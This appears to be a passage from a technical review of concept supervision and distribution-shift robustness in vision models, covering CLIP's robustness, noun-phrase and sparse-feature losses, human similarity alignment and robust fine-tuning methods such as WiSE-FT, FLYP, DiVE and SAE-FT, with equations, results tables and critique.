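When a bottleneck model predicts concepts wrongly, a person can correct them, which isn't possible with an ordinary network. If a person corrects every concept, the class prediction no longer depends on the image, so a sketch and a photo with the same concepts get the same class. Accuracy then depends on whether the concepts determine the class and whether the classifier learned to use them properly.

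Correcting concepts by hand is a weaker fallback in concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. The vector depends on both the score and the image, which helps explain why these models nearly match unrestricted networks on familiar data (64.5% against 64.7% on CelebA). But the image still influences the vector after a person corrects the score. De Santis and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the inputs and corrected some of the wrong concepts. Ordinary bottleneck models continued to respond to the corrections, while concept embedding models hardly did.

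Their own model, V-CEM, learns two central vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". An extra loss term keeps the concept's vectors close to the matching centre. Correcting a concept replaces its whole vector with the matching centre, which removes the image's influence on that vector. V-CEM also reached 64.5% on CelebA, and under noise it responded to corrections about as well as an ordinary bottleneck.

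Random noise is a crude substitute for a new domain because it degrades all concepts together. A change from photos to sketches might remove colour but leave shape intact, and a person can't supply the colour of a bird in a pencil drawing. Correcting concepts also takes work, with up to 312 attributes to check for each CUB image. Correction is most practical when the list is short and the person can judge the concepts more easily than the class. For example, someone who doesn't know the species can still see that a bird has black wings.

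## Supervising with captions, phrases and human similarity judgments

Captions are the largest source of human concepts in contrastive training. CLIP learned from them, and it handles natural distribution shifts far better than networks trained on ImageNet's class labels. Controlled experiments suggest that most of this robustness comes from the training images rather than the captions. Captions could still account for some of it, because a network that has to match a picture to "a dog with a red collar" might learn properties that stay recognizable when the style changes. CLIP would be the strongest evidence for concept supervision if captions accounted for most of its robustness.

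### Language or data

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss.

A more accurate network usually does better on shifted images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Fang and colleagues fit a curve β to networks trained on ImageNet, which gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a network's ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

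$$
\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)
$$

If networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that gets 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on these image-text pairs with CLIP's loss and another on the same images with class labels. The accuracy of both networks followed roughly the same trend under most distribution shifts, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

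They also tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of images and discarding most of the language. They took a SimCLR network trained on 15 million Flickr images without text, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description matched exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

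The other possible causes explained little. Earlier studies had found that randomly subsampling a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. More than a hundred combinations of prompts produced no real gain, and contrastive losses applied to ImageNet's own images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to collect varied images without paying anyone to label them.

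The Flickr captions were poor descriptions of the images. For example, a photograph of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The best network trained on the Flickr text was 31.5% accurate on ImageNet, and replacing the text with "a photo of a [class]" raised this to 50.5%. The experiment shows that loose web text adds no robustness, but more careful descriptions might. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

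### Training CLIP on photographs only

Varied web images might help a network recognise drawings because many different photographs teach it features that carry over, or simply because the images include drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as natural, ambiguous or renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics). They then trained classifiers to sort the 200 million LAION images left after removing duplicates. At least 7.9% were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

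Next, they trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images, either with or without renditions. They also removed stray images from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

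Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would remove it. In a 2023 study, some of the same researchers had judged CLIP more favourably after removing near-duplicates of the test images, but at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

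On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the photo-only models had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Training on varied photographs therefore seems to be enough for robustness to other photographs, but robustness to drawings comes largely from training on drawings. Some knowledge transfers from photographs to renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

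The photo-only models also had a caption for every image. Captions that name dogs in millions of photographs evidently don't ensure that a network will recognize a dog in a sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't train a version without captions, so the captions may still have helped a little. The study also affects how to interpret results for methods that start from CLIP, including the tests of Concept Contrast with CLIP backbones, because CLIP was already trained on many sketches even if the fine-tuning data contains none.

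### Contrasting noun phrases

A caption may also be weak supervision because the contrastive loss doesn't require the network to understand all of it. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, argue that a network can use the words alone to match a long caption to the right image in a batch, without knowing which adjective goes with which noun. They cite an experiment in which CLIP matched a picture of a lemon and an aubergine to "a purple lemon" rather than "a yellow lemon".

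Their method, C²LIP, adds losses for short phrases. It starts from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that treats every pairing of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, v_i \cdot t_j + b)\big)
$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $t_j$ is the vector of caption $j$, and $|B|$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and σ is the logistic function. Both τ and $b$ are learned, and τ multiplies the similarity here instead of dividing it. Because the loss classifies each pair separately, one image can have several correct texts.

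Pham and colleagues use a standard language-processing tool to extract noun phrases such as "a red couch" from each caption. They pool the text network's outputs for the words of a phrase into one vector, $c_j$, and match it to the image with the noun-phrase loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{npc}} = -\frac{1}{\mathcal{K}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{\mathcal{K}} \log \sigma\big(z'_{ij}(\tau\, v_i \cdot c_j + b)\big)
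$$

$\mathcal{K}$ is the number of phrases in the batch, and $z'_{ij}$ is 1 if phrase $j$ belongs to image $i$. Many images contain a couch and something red, so recognizing "red" and "couch" separately is no longer enough. However, common phrases such as "a man" may be true of several images in a batch. If the loss counts only an image's own phrases as correct, it will push some true matches apart.

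The cross-attended loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xac}}$, has the same form but replaces the vector of the whole image with one computed for the phrase:

$$
\hat v_i(c_j) = \sum_m a_m\, \bar v_{i,m}
$$

The vectors $\bar v_{i,m}$ represent patches of the image, and the weight $a_m$ is larger for patches more similar to the phrase. For "black sweater", most of the weight should fall on the sweater. For a phrase from another caption, the weights are still largest on the patches that resemble it most, so the network has to learn to reject even the best match. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{npc}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{xac}}$. The new losses add no parameters and no computation at test time.

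Pham and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP on about three million captioned images, with and without the new losses. SugarCrepe tests whether a model scores the true caption above one with a word added, replaced or swapped. SugarCrepe++ requires the model to score two correct captions above the wrong one.

| Test | Original SigLIP | Fine-tuned SigLIP | C²LIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, added words | 86.5 | 87.9 | 94.2 |
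| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped words | 48.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| COCO retrieval (correct item in top five) | 78.9 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.1 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

The noun-phrase loss accounts for most of the gain. It raised the SugarCrepe average from 81.7% to 85.3%, and the cross-attended loss added another 0.3 points.

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet falls by 2.4 points. Pham and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the narrow fine-tuning data, but ordinary SigLIP dropped only 0.2 points when fine-tuned on the same data, so the new training losses must cause most of it. Their other, more convincing explanation is that the phrases make the network represent the whole scene, while ImageNet rewards attention to the main object.

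The main experiments show that noun phrases help a network connect attributes with objects. They don't include any of the shifted versions of ImageNet, so they don't show that these connections hold when the domain changes.

### Building sparse features into CLIP

CLIP's own features can also be made readable during training, without first listing any concepts. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing negative entries in CLIP's final vectors with zero, using ReLU, and making the vectors much longer. In the two larger models, the vectors have 55,296 entries, 72 times the usual number for a CLIP network of that size. An average input activates only about 365 entries in one model and about 260 in the other. The result resembles the feature layer of a sparse autoencoder, but the contrastive loss trains it directly, with no decoder.

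ReLU leads to sparse vectors because two vectors without negative entries can't have a cosine similarity below zero, and they reach zero only if no feature is active in both. The easiest way to separate a dog from a guitar is therefore to give them different active features. Qin and colleagues also found that a lower cap on the learned logit scale, the inverse of the temperature, makes the vectors sparser. They have no complete explanation, but one possibility is that a lower cap reduces the effect of each difference in similarity, so the network has to push unrelated pairs closer to zero.

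The vectors have to be long for this to work. In small experiments, ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and two more forceful ways of making the features sparse reduced it further. Qin and colleagues then trained larger models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table gives their zero-shot accuracy, with Sparse+ denoting the model with the lower cap.

| Test set | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
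| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| ObjectNet | 75.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 67.1 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Sparse CLIP scores 0.9 points lower than dense CLIP on ImageNet but averages 0.8 points higher on the five shifted sets. Nearly all of this gain comes from ImageNet-A. On the other four sets, Sparse CLIP averages 76.2% and dense CLIP 76.3%. Readable features therefore reduce accuracy only slightly here, but they don't make the model consistently more robust. The training data also come from the web, so the sketches are probably not a new domain.

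To measure readability, Qin and colleagues took the images that activate each feature and computed their average similarity in OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet's training images, the sparse models scored 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.52 for two existing sparse autoencoders. A high score shows that the images resemble one another, but not that the feature represents a single concept, since a feature that responds to dogs on lawns could also score well.

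Sparse CLIP found the right COCO image for a caption 43.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for dense CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject, while COCO captions usually mention several. C²LIP had the opposite weakness, improving on COCO but losing accuracy on ImageNet. A loss that makes concepts more explicit may therefore help one task and hurt another, depending on whether it favours the main object or the whole scene.

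### Text anchors for domain generalization

CLIP's text network can also supervise a different image network. Several methods for domain generalization train a network to imitate both CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, argue that the image vectors do harm because they contain information about style. The researchers measured how much information about the domain remained in the representations of PACS images and their captions. Image networks retained a substantial amount, while text networks retained almost none, even though the captions described the style.

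Their method therefore uses only text. For each class $k$, it computes the embedding $t_k$ of "a photo of a [class]" and keeps it fixed as an anchor. The theoretical aim is an information bottleneck, which minimizes

$$
-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z;X \mid Y).
$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The representation $Z$ should reveal the label $Y$, but nothing more about the image $X$ once the label is known. Lyou and colleagues approximate this with three losses. One is InfoNCE with the image as the anchor example and the class texts as candidates. The other two use the average $\bar z_k$ of the length-1 image vectors of class $k$ in a batch:

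$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{|K_B|}\sum_{k} \cos(t_k, \bar z_k), \qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{|K_B|}\sum_{k} \|\bar z_k\| ,
$$

where $|K_B|$ is the number of classes in the batch. The alignment loss moves the class average towards its text. The compression loss moves the images of a class towards each other: two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71, and two identical vectors have an average of length 1.

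The compression loss contains no text. It is a form of feature alignment, and its ideal solution is class collapse, which would remove differences in style but also any information about ears or fur colour. The text names only the class, so the concept supervision is much narrower than a caption could provide.

The reported accuracy is very high. With a ResNet-50, the method averages 75.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods in the comparison. With a CLIP backbone, it averages 86.3%, compared with 79.2%. But some of the controls, all with a ResNet-50, also do well:

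| Version | Office-Home | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, anchors random at first and then learned | 71.4 | 93.7 | not reported |
| Full method, fixed random anchors | 76.6 | 95.5 | 36.4 |
| Text anchors without the compression loss | 76.0 | 94.2 | 37.3 |
| Full method, text anchors | 79.0 | 96.9 | 58.3 |

The version in the top row resembles an ordinary classifier, since its anchors have no meaning and change during training. It still reaches 93.7% on PACS, about eight points above the usual ERM result with the same backbone. Much of the advantage over earlier methods on PACS must therefore come from other factors, such as the training settings, rather than from the text or the compression.

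Text anchors beat random ones by only 1.4 points on PACS and 2.4 on Office-Home, but by 21.9 on DomainNet. Text anchors may help more with DomainNet's 345 classes because they place "couch" near "chair", while random anchors don't reflect such relationships. Anchors from two language models trained without images worked about as well as CLIP's on Office-Home, which supports this explanation. However, both weaker versions on DomainNet do worse than a linear classifier on the frozen network (41.2%), so part of the gap may come from poor training rather than from the meaning of the text.

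The results are also some evidence against Liu and colleagues' argument that crowded representations generalize badly, since the compression loss encourages crowding but raised accuracy in all three columns. Crowding may be harmless if the network can still separate the classes in the new domain.

Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained networks may already have seen images like those in the test domains. They also tested DINOv2, a network trained without labels, which they consider less likely to have this problem. Their method still clearly beat a linear classifier, but they conclude that such data leakage obscures how much methods improve generalization.

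### Human odd-one-out judgments

People can judge that two images belong together without saying why. In an odd-one-out test, they see three images and choose the one that fits least. If the images show a dog, a green lizard and a leaf, choosing the leaf suggests that being an animal matters more to them than being green. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) uses such judgments to train image networks. Ordinary networks often recognize close relationships, such as those between dog breeds, but miss broad ones. In one network the paper examines, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

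Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the method, AligNet, first trains a teacher model to predict them. The teacher applies a learned transformation, $x' = Wx + b$, to SigLIP's image vectors to fit judgments about 1,854 objects from the THINGS dataset. The training targets are probabilities that reflect how uncertain people were. A penalty keeps $W$ close to a simple rescaling to preserve the fine distinctions in the original vectors. The teacher predicted 61.7% of human choices correctly, close to the 66.7% maximum set by disagreement among people.

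Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to group ImageNet images into broad clusters and built new triplets, with two images from one cluster and the third from another. For images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the teacher's three pairwise similarities become probabilities:

$$
p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S'_{ij}/\tau',\; S'_{ik}/\tau',\; S'_{jk}/\tau'\big)
$$

The student network produces probabilities $q$ in the same way. Its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over triplets, plus a penalty for moving its weights away from their starting values:

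$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} \sum_{r=1}^{3} p_{s,r} \log \frac{p_{s,r}}{q_{s,r}} + \lambda \|\theta^* - \theta\|_2^2
$$

Suppose the images are a lizard, a dog and a leaf, and both temperatures are 1. The teacher assigns a similarity of 2 to the lizard and dog and 0 to the other pairs, so the probability of the lizard–dog pair is 79%. If the student instead assigns 2 to the lizard and leaf and 0 to the other pairs, the divergence is 1.36. It falls to 0.30 if the student assigns 1 to both the lizard–dog and lizard–leaf pairs and 0 to the dog and leaf. Unlike an ordinary positive pair, a triplet can therefore teach degrees of similarity.

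The fine-tuned networks matched people's similarity judgments much better, especially on triplets that compared broad categories. On these triplets, they matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before fine-tuning and 66% to 69% afterwards. Accuracy on new classes learned from one labelled image each improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset.

Accuracy also improved under distribution shift. It rose for every network on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, and on four BREEDS benchmarks, in which the training and test images of a class come from different subgroups, such as different breeds of dog. Training on the triplets brings members of a broad category together, which is close to what BREEDS tests. BREEDS also consists of ImageNet classes, so AligNet may already have used images of the held-out subgroups, although without their labels.

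Some of the gain could come from imitating a strong teacher rather than from the human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet with an unaligned control. When the two gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with AligNet than with the control. This is good evidence that the judgments changed what the network treats as similar. Showing that they also made it more robust would require comparing the two networks' accuracy on the shifted test sets. Both kinds of shift involve photographs, so the gains may not extend to drawings.

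### Concept training in language models

A language-model experiment tests whether the effect of concept supervision lasts. Language models normally learn to predict one exact next word, even when others would fit. In "this sticker can be placed here", for example, "attached" would do as well as "placed". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, treat such a set of synonyms, $T^*$, as a concept and reward the model for their total probability in context $S$:

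$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid S)
$$

If the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "attached" 0.15 and "put" 0.1, the ordinary loss for "placed" is 1.61 and the concept loss is 0.80. The model itself generates the candidate synonyms, and either its word vectors or an instruction-tuned version of the model filters them.

Zhang and colleagues trained nine models with one to eight billion parameters. After concept training, the models' sentence vectors matched human similarity judgments more closely than after ordinary training on the same text. Random synonym sets made the match worse, so the meaning of the sets mattered. On text from a different collection, the concept-trained models predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better but did slightly worse over all words.

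They then fine-tuned every version with the same contrastive loss on sentences. The table shows the correlation with human similarity judgments, multiplied by 100, for one model, Qwen 3 1.7B.

| Earlier training | Before contrastive fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 42.50 | 79.64 |
| Ordinary next-word training | 44.19 | 80.05 |
| Concept training | 48.49 | 79.77 |
| Random synonym sets | 18.94 | 79.90 |

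Contrastive fine-tuning removed almost all the difference, including the damage from the random sets. For each of the nine models trained on this collection of text, the versions ended within 0.9 points of one another. The pattern was the same on a separate set of 15 classification, clustering and ranking tasks.

The versions might still differ on other tasks, and the result may not apply to images. But it suggests that the pairs used in a later contrastive stage can matter far more than the concepts a model learned before it. The effects of concept supervision may last longer if it stays in the loss during that stage, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

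## Fine-tuning CLIP without losing its concepts

Fine-tuning CLIP usually makes it more accurate on the target task and often less accurate on other kinds of images. Training on a narrower dataset can damage the concepts CLIP already has. Most remedies keep the network's weights, its training loss or the layout of its representations close to the original. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAE-FT, which instead tries to preserve individual concepts. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features the original model detects in an image and penalizes the fine-tuned model for activating other features.

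SAE-FT uses concepts to protect a representation that contrastive training has already produced. Its task loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so it doesn't use them to choose which images form a pair.

### What fine-tuning gains and loses

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. The last row of the table shows their method, WiSE-FT.

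| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| New linear classifier only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Whole image network | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

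Fine-tuning the whole image network raises accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Accuracy rises on ImageNetV2, which closely repeats ImageNet, and falls by 12.3 points on ImageNet-A.

Accuracy on the target task doesn't measure how much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning. When Wortsman and colleagues changed only the learning rate used to fine-tune a smaller CLIP model, the accuracy of two versions differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Someone who chooses settings by ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the less robust version.

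The damage also extends to unrelated tasks. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call this concept forgetting, and they found it with all six fine-tuning methods they tested. To measure it on a dataset $D$ that played no part in fine-tuning, they fit a new linear classifier to the original model's representations and another to the fine-tuned model's:

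$$
\Delta_{\text{LP}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(D) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}(D)
$$

A negative value means the model has forgotten something. New classifiers are fitted because fine-tuning can move the image vectors away from CLIP's text vectors. Classification by class name may then fail even though the image vectors still separate the classes.

### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT fine-tunes CLIP in the usual way and then averages the new weights, $\theta_1$, with the original ones, $\theta_0$:

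$$
\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1
$$

Wortsman and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain. The averaged model in the table beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on every test set, and it takes no extra computation to run.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally produces one that does no better than chance. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and accuracy stays high for every weighted average of the two. If only the linear classifier has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that, in this case, the original model was more confident on distribution-shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average tended to agree with whichever model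 was better suited to the image.

The method is less reliable when the original model is poor at the task. Morelli and colleagues report that averaging with α at 0.5 lowered a smaller CLIP model's score on iWildCam's wildlife photographs from 35.6 to 30.8 at unseen camera locations. The original model had scored only 11.0. Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain of 6.2 points with their larger model.

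### Keeping the contrastive loss

Plain fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with cross-entropy and usually leaves the text network unchanged. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps the contrastive loss. Its method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the image and text networks to match images with captions.

With a ViT-B/16 model, FLYP reached 82.6% on ImageNet and averaged 60.2% on the same five shifted sets, compared with 81.4% and 54.8% for plain fine-tuning. Much of this robustness doesn't require a contrastive loss. LP-FT, which fits a linear classifier before fine-tuning the whole image network with cross-entropy, reached 81.8% and 60.5%. FLYP has a clearer advantage after weight averaging, with 63.2% on the shifted sets compared with 61.8% for LP-FT.

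Goyal and colleagues suspect that FLYP works because its loss matches the one used in pretraining. Training both networks with cross-entropy instead lowered the iWildCam score by 2 points on familiar cameras and 0.6 on new ones, and freezing the text network lowered it by 2.5 and 1.3. They also tried removing false negatives, such as one dog's caption being treated as a mismatch for another dog's image, but this reduced accuracy by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images with two classes. They have no full explanation for why matching the original loss matters so much.

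### Preserving the geometry

DiVE, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, combines FLYP with their requirement that all reference embeddings move together. If $u_j$ is the change in the embedding of reference image $j$ and $v_j$ the change for its caption, the two added losses are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{avl}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\big(\|u_j - m\|^2 + \|v_j - m\|^2\big), \qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pvl}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\|u_j - v_j\|^2 ,
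$$

where $B$ is the number of reference pairs in the batch and $m$ is a running average of all the changes. The average vector loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avl}}$, preserves the overall arrangement, and the pairwise loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pvl}}$, keeps each image in the same position relative to its caption.

Suzuki and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of embeddings before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.981 for DiVE and 0.825 for FLYP. DiVE also preserved more of CLIP's ability to classify images from ten other datasets by class name than FLYP or plain fine-tuning did. Average accuracy was 66.0% for the original model, 63.7% after DiVE, 49.5% after FLYP and 35.7% after plain fine-tuning. On a dataset of flower species, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 71.0% to 16.0%.

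It is less clear that the embeddings need the freedom to move. Suzuki and colleagues report that DiVE moved the embeddings, which have length 1, by only 0.001 or less on average. SnD, which requires image embeddings to stay identical, did worse, but its penalty had a weight of 1 while DiVE's had a weight of 1,000. Suzuki and colleagues say that a stronger SnD penalty preserved the geometry better but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. SnD also leaves the captions unconstrained, which could explain part of the difference.

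DiVE needs a reference set, in this case three million captioned images. Each training epoch took 64% longer than with FLYP and used 2.7 times as much memory.

### The SAE-FT penalties

SAE-FT first trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the original model's representations of the training images. For ViT-B/16, each representation has 512 entries, and the SAE has 2,048 features but keeps only the 16 strongest for each image. Morelli and colleagues then freeze the SAE and fine-tune the image network and a linear classifier.

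At each step, they pass the image through both the original and the current network. Let $r^0$ and $r$ be the two representations, and $s^0$ and $s$ the corresponding SAE features. With $\Delta r = r - r^0$ and $\Delta s = s - s^0$, the residual penalty is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} = \|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|_2^2 ,
$$

where the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. It penalizes any part of the change that the SAE features don't account for. Rearranging the terms shows exactly what has to stay constant:

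$$
\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s = (r - W_d s) - (r^0 - W_d s^0)
$$

Each bracket is the SAE's reconstruction error for one of the two models, so the penalty is zero if the error stays the same. The penalty restricts the change through the limit of 16 active features per image. Morelli and colleagues describe it as keeping the change within the span of the feature directions, but 2,048 directions will normally span all 512 dimensions, so that condition alone would rule out nothing.

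The other penalty applies to features that were inactive in the original model. If $m_k$ is 1 when feature $k$ was active on this image and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the number of features, the penalty is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k| .
$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(\lambda_{\text{resid}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}})$. Because the SAE always keeps 16 features, a feature can drop out only if another replaces it, so penalizing new features also discourages dropping old ones. A feature that stays active can grow or shrink without penalty.

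In an example from Morelli and colleagues, the original model mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck, and SAE-FT corrects this by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint". Suppose the representation has four entries. The SAE has features for ladder, red paint and cargo bed, each aligned with one of the first three entries, and no feature covers the fourth. It keeps the two strongest features. The original representation of the fire truck is (0.4, 0.8, 0, 0.2). The last column of the table shows a plain L2 penalty, $\|\Delta r\|_2^2$, for comparison.

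| New representation | What changed | Residual penalty | New-feature penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0.2) | More ladder, less red paint | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.2) | Cargo bed replaces red paint | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| (0.4, 0.8, 0, 0.7) | Change that no feature describes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The L2 penalty is higher for the useful change in the top row than for the unexplained one in the bottom row. SAE-FT penalizes only the unexplained change and the replacement.

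SAE-FT adds little computation. Storing the representations of ImageNet's training images took 56 minutes on one A100 graphics card, and training the SAE took another 14 minutes. Together, these steps add about 5% to the computation for ten epochs of fine-tuning.

### How far the representations drift

Morelli and colleagues applied the original model's SAE to several fine-tuned models. Feature overlap is the share of an image's active features that were also active in the original model, averaged over images. Unexplained variance is the SAE's squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the representations, so a value above 1 means the SAE does worse than always predicting the mean. CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same images, ignoring rotation and uniform scaling.

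| Model | Feature overlap | Unexplained variance | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.19 | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| L2 penalty | 0.67 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| SAE-FT | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Plain fine-tuning preserves about 3 of the 16 active features, WiSE-FT 7, the L2 penalty 11, and SAE-FT 12 or 13. The overlap can't establish Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that plain fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts, because an unexplained variance of 1.28 means that the SAE no longer fits the model. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, the concepts may remain in other directions, where a new linear classifier could find them. However, the low CKA shows that the representations have changed by more than a rotation.

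Overlap may also exaggerate the drift under the L2 penalty. If an image's 16th and 17th strongest features have almost the same activation, a tiny change can swap their ranks. This would help explain why a third of the features change while the other two measures hardly change.

### How much the concepts add

The table below gives ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch. The PCA baseline penalizes changes outside the 16 directions that capture the most variation in the original representations, and it uses the same directions for every image.

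| Method | What it adds to plain fine-tuning | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | (not fine-tuned) | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | contrastive loss | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| CAR-FT | matching the original's responses to prompts about context | 81.9 | 62.5 |
| CaRot | contrastive loss and matching a running average of the model | 83.1 | 63.7 |
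| WiSE-FT | averaging with the original weights | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | contrastive loss and prompts about misleading features | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| L1 penalty | small changes, entry by entry | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| PCA penalty | changes in 16 fixed directions | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| L2 penalty | small changes overall | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | changes in existing features | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT has the highest average on the shifted sets, 5.5 points above plain fine-tuning. But the L2 penalty, which uses no concepts, improves on plain fine-tuning by 5.4 points. The 0.1-point difference between the two methods is no larger than the standard deviation across SAE-FT's three runs. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over direct regularization is marginal and that L2 recovers most of the robustness.

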